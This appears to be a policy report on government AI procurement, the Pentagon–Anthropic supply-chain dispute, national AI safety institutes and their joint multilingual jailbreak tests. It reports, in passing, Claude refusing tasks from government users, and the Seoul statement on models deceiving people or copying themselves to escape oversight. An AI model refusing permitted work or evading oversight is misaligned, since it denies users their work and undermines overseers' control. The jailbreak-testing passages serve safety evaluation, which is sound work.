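The market for independent testing needs customers more than grants. If public buyers do not ask for an independent report, a supplier has little reason to pay for one. If they do, the supplier may choose the tester, and a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Public buyers could reduce this conflict by choosing the testers themselves or accepting only firms that meet a common standard.

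Like the AI Security Institute, a private tester needs the developer's consent for deeper access. A reseller cannot give that consent, so the British plan has the same problem as flowdown in the United States.

### How much is government business worth?

A purchasing condition works only if a developer would rather accept it than lose the sale. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion. Even if the Pentagon had paid OpenAI the full amount within a year, it would have come to

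$200 million / $13 billion ≈ 1.5%

of that revenue.

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first, because in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for a year. The companies presumably hoped that officials would come to depend on the products and pay more later. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA and OpenAI agreed a new discount in September 2026, with charges based on use instead of a flat fee. Under such pricing, the more officials use a developer's models, the more it earns from the government and the more it could lose by refusing the government's terms.

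These figures leave out the AI that agencies buy as part of cloud services and other software. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon compete for much more of that spending than just chatbot sales. Because the final clause covers AI in office software, a company like Microsoft could risk losing much more business by rejecting it than a developer that sells only models.

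Suppliers have bargaining power too, because only a few companies make frontier models and an agency that rejects one may have to settle for a worse product. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then narrowed the clause and softened many of its terms.

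Britain has less to offer developers. The procurement scheme in its October Budget is worth £60 million (about $80 million), or 0.6% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and the government designed it to support the British AI industry. British buyers could probably persuade a frontier developer to supply a test report or an audit log, but not to delay a release.

Government terms may have more effect if other customers adopt them. Once a developer has set up an audit log or a trial period for federal agencies, it can offer it to everyone at little extra cost. Zava advises private companies to copy the GSA clause's evaluation period and its seven-day notice of harmful changes into their own contracts. Private customers account for most of the leading developers' revenue, so developers would find it much harder to refuse a term that many of these customers demanded.

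## What happens when the government buyer wants fewer limits?

A government can also use its position as a customer to press a developer to remove safety limits. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused. The administration then tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and defence contractor, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully.

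### The contract and the two limits

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

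Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical way to enforce them.

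The department accepted these limits at first, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. But in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, the department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions, but not these two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract the department uses to buy AI.

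Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it did not, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation would imply that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply that its product was essential to it.

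### Who should set the limits?

The department's case starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but nobody elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander would have to follow dozens of private policies as well as the law, and some of their terms would be hard to apply quickly. For example, a system that defends a ship against a drone swarm may have to fire before a person can react. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, a condition a military would understandably reject.

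Replacing a model also takes time once contractors have built it into their systems. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) stresses the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. According to WFMD, an American radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the two limits would have restricted the department little, but from its point of view they added only a private company's interpretation of what the words meant.

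Anthropic's argument about weapons was that Claude was not reliable enough. Amodei told the department that Claude could not be depended on for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A developer is well placed to make this judgement because it has seen its model fail in tests that the customer has not seen, much as a manufacturer may refuse to certify an engine for a use it was not built for.

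Anthropic argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial data brokers. An analyst can study a few hundred of these records, but a model could combine millions of them into profiles of individuals. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against surveillance that is already legal. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

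Anthropic denied that it wanted a veto over military decisions. The department could buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

The reliability argument is the stronger one for a supplier to make, because it relies on what the supplier knows about its own product. The surveillance argument is mostly about what the law should be, which Congress could settle by passing a law. The department's argument is a good reason for it to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to stop others from buying it.

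### What the government ordered

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker that supplies the military from using Claude to answer emails from airlines. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this restriction.

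The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. It relied on two laws that let the department keep a supplier out of sensitive systems to reduce the risk of sabotage or tampering. Under such a designation, a contractor cannot supply the department with covered systems that contain the excluded product, or hire the product's maker as a subcontractor on those systems, but can still use the product in unrelated commercial work. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told officials to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts.

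The older law, which Congress passed in 2010, requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while still negotiating with Anthropic. His four-page assessment described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

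Civilian agencies also moved quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi platform and removed the company from its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The Treasury, the State Department and several others cancelled or blocked use of Claude within days.

A court order suspended this part of the ban in late March, and by autumn agencies could again buy Claude through GSA under Anthropic's $1 offer, which the company extended to the end of October. On 27 October, GSA announced a new agreement (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Agencies now get 40% off Anthropic's usage-based prices, with no minimum purchase commitment. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the agreement was announced.

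### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the department had relied on two laws, and it filed both on 9 March. It challenged the designation under the 2010 law in a federal district court in California, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The second law, from 2018, lets an excluded company petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

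| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: request to suspend it refused |
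| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Latest position | Designation blocked | Designation in force, with a request for a rehearing pending on 20 November |

In California, Judge Lin first issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restored the situation as it was before 27 February. The government appealed in April, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the ruling from Washington.

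In her August judgment, Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her best evidence was Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban, and that the 2010 law concerns covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms. She rejected only the claim that the president had exceeded his own powers.

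The technical evidence also favoured Anthropic. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the company cannot change it or switch it off, and the department tests each new version before use. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

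The judges in Washington deferred much more to the department. In April they declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had made much the same point to explain why Claude should not control weapons.

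In September's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" can mean to control something skilfully, so a supplier can be a risk without intending any harm. He found that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by the contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court thought the department was motivated by the disputed contract term, not by Anthropic's views on AI regulation.

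The majority also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. This is a fair concern about a supplier's models in general, but it is weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because the refusals Lin examined, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Under the majority's reading, she argued, any contractor able to enforce a restriction the department thinks unreasonable becomes a risk. A satellite company that stopped sending images once the Pentagon had used up its monthly allowance might then count as one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for all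 technology contractors. CCIA represents technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, but Henderson makes the same point.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement, since a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary", but it does not explain why one court saw retaliation for speech and the other saw a contract dispute.

For now, the department may keep removing Claude and bar its use in Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The California ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. On 13 October, the company asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse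 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a forecast on.

### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that the contract's references to existing law and OpenAI's technical safeguards would rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This gave the department the phrase it wanted while letting OpenAI tell its staff and customers that it still had limits.

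In a leaked memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but the arrangement does have a weakness, because terms that repeat existing law do not restrict surveillance that is already legal. Protection against that surveillance depends on OpenAI's technical safeguards and on whether the company would let them block a lawful request.

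Less is public about the other developers' terms. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so any company that has signed one since has presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. He told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some of those suppliers' employees evidently shared the concerns. A group of employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

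### How much of this was purchasing power?

The contract gave the department little leverage. At its full value it was worth $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025, and Anthropic was willing to lose that money. The company told the California court that the full set of orders would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Because the main threat was to Anthropic's sales to everyone else, Lin held that the administration had used its power as a sovereign and not just its rights as a customer. If the department had only ended the contract, Anthropic would have lost comparatively little and would probably have had no case.

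Advocates of using procurement to make AI safer usually assume that the buyer wants more safeguards. The Pentagon rewarded Anthropic's caution with a clearance and a $200 million agreement, then penalised the company for the same two limits. The Trump administration was already in office when the department adopted Claude Gov and signed the agreement, so a change of government does not explain the reversal. In March, GSA drafted a similar demand for civilian contracts but later dropped it.

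Government agencies also don't act as a single buyer. While the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model. Export controls on the company's most advanced models followed in June, and a GSA discount followed in October. If a developer weakened its safeguards to please one agency, another could want them restored.

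Anthropic kept its two limits, but it is an unusual supplier. Its private sales were growing fast, and it could pay for two lawsuits at once. The injunction arrived within a month, so nobody knows how long Anthropic would have held out against the full ban. The case also can't show whether rivals accepted the department's terms out of fear or agreement, or whether the military's use of AI became more dangerous as a result. A small company that depended on the Pentagon for most of its income would have found it much harder to refuse, and might not have survived the six months between Trump's order and Judge Lin's final ruling.

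## How do countries organise this work and share it?

The Pentagon could pressure Anthropic partly because Anthropic is an American company. Most governments have no frontier developer at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction in this position whose market, influence or rules still affect how companies deploy models. Several middle powers have built their own testing bodies anyway, and many of these work together in an international network that also includes the British and American laboratories.

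### Eight national bodies

None of the eight bodies below can compel a developer to hand over a model.

| Country and body | Host | Founded | Money or staff | Main tasks | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Industry ministry | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million more promised in 2026 | Research grants, government projects, joint tests | None |
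| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 | About 30 staff in 2025 | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | None |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 | S$50 million for the centre, from 2022 | Testing methods, especially across languages | None |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | Evaluation, research, policy advice | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
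| France: INESIA | Four public bodies, steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | January 2025 | Its members' staff | Evaluation, research, help for regulators | None of its own |
| India: IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | January 2025 | About $2.4 million for the mission's whole safety programme | Research projects at universities | None |
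| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million | Testing, advice to regulators | None; existing regulators enforce the law |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Universities, laboratories and state think tanks | February 2025 | No published budget | Research exchange, contact with foreign institutes | None; other agencies regulate AI |

The funding amounts are hard to compare. Singapore's figure covers a research centre that opened two years before it became the national institute and that also does other work.

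### What the designs gain and lose

Australia followed Britain in putting its institute inside a ministry. A minister can set up such a unit quickly, and its officials can approach companies on the government's behalf. But the minister can also keep an awkward finding private. A government that wants a developer to build data centres in the country may not want its institute to criticise that developer's model.

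Australia also took part in testing before it had an institute. In early 2025 it joined a multilingual test with researchers from five outside groups, including the Gradient Institute and a branch of the national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Borrowing researchers is cheap, but they go back to their other jobs when the test ends.

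Canada runs policy and foreign relations from an office in its industry ministry and leaves most of the research to others. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) announced an initial budget of C$50 million over five years. More than half of that, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists. The National Research Council, a government agency, carries out other projects that officials choose.

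By late 2025 these two routes had produced 25 projects, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. CIFAR had funded ten grants for risky ideas and two longer collaborations, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on AI's bias against dialects. The other 13 projects were with the research council and covered subjects such as deepfakes and autonomous agents. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts CIFAR's 2025 awards at C$2.4 million. If the C$27 million covers the same five years as the institute's budget, it averages C$5.4 million a year, more than twice what CIFAR awarded in 2025.

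Academics who win grants can choose their own questions and publish what they find, so this design protects independence well. But it is slower, and a university is a poor place to keep an unreleased model or classified information about weapons. India spreads its work even more widely, with a small central office and projects at universities around the country. Canada now wants to do more testing. The strategy the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched in June promised "transparent evaluations" of AI models, and the law firm Blakes reports that the government intends to invest C$50 million in expanding the institute.

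Japan and South Korea put their institutes inside technical agencies, as the United States did with NIST. An agency already has engineers, computers and procedures, and its distance from ministers may make its findings more credible. But the institute must follow the agency's pay and hiring rules and compete with the agency's older work for money. These institutes tend to work the way their host agencies do. Japan's has mostly written guides, which suits an agency that sets examinations and publishes security advice.

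China's association is the loosest of the eight. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry, and each keeps its own staff and funding. Such a group can form in weeks, but a developer that wants to share a model, or a foreign government that wants an agreement, can't be sure which member can make commitments for the others. France's INESIA has a similar structure with stronger central direction. It has no legal existence, but the prime minister's security secretariat helps to steer it, and one of its four members is the national cybersecurity agency, which already handles secrets.

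An institute's country seems to matter more for its access to models than its design does. The British and American institutes have very different hosts, but both test models before release. Australia copied the British design without gaining comparable access. Singapore's institute sits in a university and still led the network's largest tests, but it ran them on models already available.

### The international network

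Officials from nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) set four priorities: research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything.

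The United States chaired the network at first. In December 2025, Britain became its coordinator and the network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced both changes in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members usually meet alongside a big AI research conference, which many of the people they need to talk to already attend. They met in Vancouver in July 2025, San Diego that December and Seoul in July 2026.

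The network has published a research agenda on AI-generated content and the results of three joint tests. In February 2026 it added eight points on which members agreed and five open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists in full. Members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start, report the uncertainty in their results, and consider different languages and cultures. Few experts would object to any of the eight points. The open questions are harder and include what evaluators should keep secret.

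In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide covers automated tests, often with a second language model as the judge, and is meant for independent testing firms that use existing tests. It leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

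Twenty months after its launch, the network had issued guidance on the easiest kind of evaluation, but not on the kinds that reveal most about serious danger. It started there because it expects new testing firms to run automated tests first. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will work on guidance for agents next.

### One joint test in ten languages

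In February 2025, the network tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. All ten members except the United States took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in full.

Singapore's institute led the work and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Australia repeated the Mandarin test and Japan repeated the Japanese test on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up changed the results.

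The full set had 699 prompts, though testing in some languages used only part of it. The set included 251 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The others concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third language model rated each answer as acceptable or not. People at the institutes then rated the answers in their own languages, and where the two ratings differed, the human one counted.

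The institutes did not reveal which model was which. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but their scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English scores. They did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. The two models also differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, so one product can be much safer than another in the same language.

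Privacy was a surprise, because English did worse than several other languages. For Model A, it was about eight points behind the best of them. That gap is less impressive than it looks. With 148 privacy prompts and a success rate near 85%, the difference between two languages has a standard error of about

√(2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 148) ≈ 0.042

if the two sets of answers are independent. The 95% margin is then about eight points either way. The languages used translations of the same prompts, which probably reduces the error, but picking the best of nine languages for the comparison exaggerates the gap. Model B's gap of about 14 points is harder to put down to chance.

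Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between results in English and other languages to differences in what the models wrote, and the rest to human judgement. In several languages, the models opened with a warning and then gave some of the harmful instructions anyway. In Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili, they more often produced nonsense, which is hard to mark because it is neither safe nor dangerous.

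The judging model was another source of error. It disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin. It often too readily accepted answers that included a warning. In one case, a user with a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model being tested explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judging model accepted this answer as factual and cautious, but the human marker rejected it because it helped the user invade someone's privacy.

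Law and culture also affected the results. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help someone break copyright law.

Most languages had one run and only a few human markers. The test covered two open-weight models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. It was mainly useful for working out the method. In its July 2026 guide, the network now advises evaluators to check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample, and the disagreements in Japanese and Telugu support that advice.

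### Who gets to run the tests

The third joint test, in July 2025, tested agents instead of chatbots and raised some of the same problems. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the better agent behaved safely in about 57% of tasks in its best language. One judging model disagreed with people about 23% of the time, and another about 28%. In the part on hacking, the agents ran into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so those faults may have caused some of the failures.

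Members had very unequal roles in these tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each of the ten members did in all three tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The published records show no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, but Singapore ran them and scored the answers with its own tools.

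The automated judges in the third test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member, so no Indian institute could help to correct the errors in Telugu and Hindi. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the tools, but they do not say that the division of labour caused the errors.

They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. This would cost more, and ten institutes using ten methods might produce results that can't be compared. Australia and Japan's repeat runs suggest a cheaper compromise, in which one institute sets the method and others check it. It is unclear how many members want a larger role. Canada, for example, can afford to run models itself, but the records can't show whether it chose not to.

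The United States missed the third test, and Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise by the network after it. The American centre still tests models with its British counterpart, and it published the network's agreed principles on its own site, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that the American withdrawal from joint testing leaves the network's coordination "increasingly nominal".

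### Britain and America test a Chinese model

In July 2026 the two laboratories examined the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The laboratories published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave defenders a few days' notice before attackers could run their own copies.

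They first used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight hacking model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

The laboratories then tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, UK AISI's older 32-step cyber range. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models finished in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to its ability.

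The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's were on but did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Ordinary customers of the American companies would have to get past those safeguards, so the gap in the capabilities an attacker can use is probably smaller than the gap in the scores. The assessment was also narrow, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the laboratories could run.

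Two laboratories with similar methods produced a useful result within a week of the model's release, which would have been difficult for ten. The choice of model also made cooperation easier, since neither government needed help from an American developer and both wanted to know how much Chinese models had advanced.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that can't run such tests can still use what others publish. Britain announced at the Bletchley summit in 2023 that Yoshua Bengio would lead a scientific review for the governments present. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two short updates also came out in late 2025, because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology.

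UK AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. The writers review existing research and do no testing of their own. More than 100 experts contribute, advised by a panel that over 30 governments nominated (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*). The panel comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text. They describe the evidence and the disagreements about it without recommending policies.

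Member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, approve the summary of each report line by line. A government can't block a finding in the AI report, so the report is faster to produce and more independent. But no government has committed itself to the findings, so a minister can ignore them with little consequence.

The report also involves countries outside the network, including China and India, which each had a member on the panel for the first full edition. Its weakness is that it relies mostly on published evidence. It leaves out the private results that UK AISI sends to developers and security agencies, even though these are often the most worrying.

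### What members cannot share

Most of the network's members have no public record of testing a leading model before its release. Canada's institute has an agreement with Cohere, a Canadian developer, but Cohere's models are not among the most capable. Other members depend on American companies for access to such models, and those companies gain less from each additional government tester. A second tester may find flaws the first missed, but a tenth would mostly repeat earlier work, and each one adds another place from which the model could leak.

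Secrecy also divides the members, because some findings are too dangerous to publish. In the network's July 2026 paper on this problem, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about aims and methods but withhold test questions on weapons and details of successful jailbreaks.

Friendly governments can exchange some of this material privately. Canada and the United Kingdom agreed on 13 October to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels" for sensitive reports (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four of the network's ten members belong to it. The other six (France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU) would need separate arrangements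 to see the same reports.

China's absence is a bigger gap, because Chinese companies make many of the strongest models that anyone can download. The network's members can test these models, but they have no regular way to exchange findings with Chinese testers. China has also started its own Shanghai-based body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which has 29 participating countries according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). India has joined neither that body nor the network.

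### Britain's offers to middle powers

Britain spent much of 2026 offering to help other countries test AI. In April, after UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos, then technology secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers on AI security. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She added that this cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

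The case for working together grew stronger over the summer, when the American government temporarily limited access to the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes middle powers realising that American technology may come with more conditions than they had hoped. It recommends that Britain build shared capacity with allies, because none of them could afford it alone.

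Canada wanted a new international AI safety organisation, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The partnership that Canada and Britain renewed three weeks later was more modest. Besides sharing sensitive reports, they agreed to work on compatible security standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Staff exchanges may be the most useful of these, because an evaluator who spends six months at UK AISI takes home skills that a written guide can't teach.

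On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It did not say which countries would be involved, how many staff would do the work or who would pay. UK AISI has little spare time because it must also keep testing each new American model and rebuild the tests those models have beaten.

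Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. It does need them to limit what developers may build. Training other governments' evaluators is a smaller aim that needs neither country's permission, because Britain's testing software is free and many capable models are open to anyone. But Britain can't give its partners access to unreleased models, because the developers decide who gets it. In September the White House objected to developers giving that access even to Britain.

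## How do governments present this work abroad?

British ministers now offer to help other countries test AI, but they describe the work differently than they did at Bletchley Park in 2023. Governments then talked mainly about preventing catastrophe. By 2026 they talked more often about security, trust or economic growth. The change appears in the declarations from four summits and in the names of the bodies that do the testing.

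### Four summits

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration covers both deliberate misuse and loss of control, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also lists bias, fairness and privacy among the issues governments need to address. The signatories promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and to support an international research network, but did not require anything of companies.

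In Seoul in May 2024, governments put innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "interrelated goals". Ministers were more specific about the dangers than they had been at Bletchley, even though the broader agenda looks like a dilution. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

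Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed the Bletchley Declaration but are on neither list of signatories, and the published texts do not explain why.

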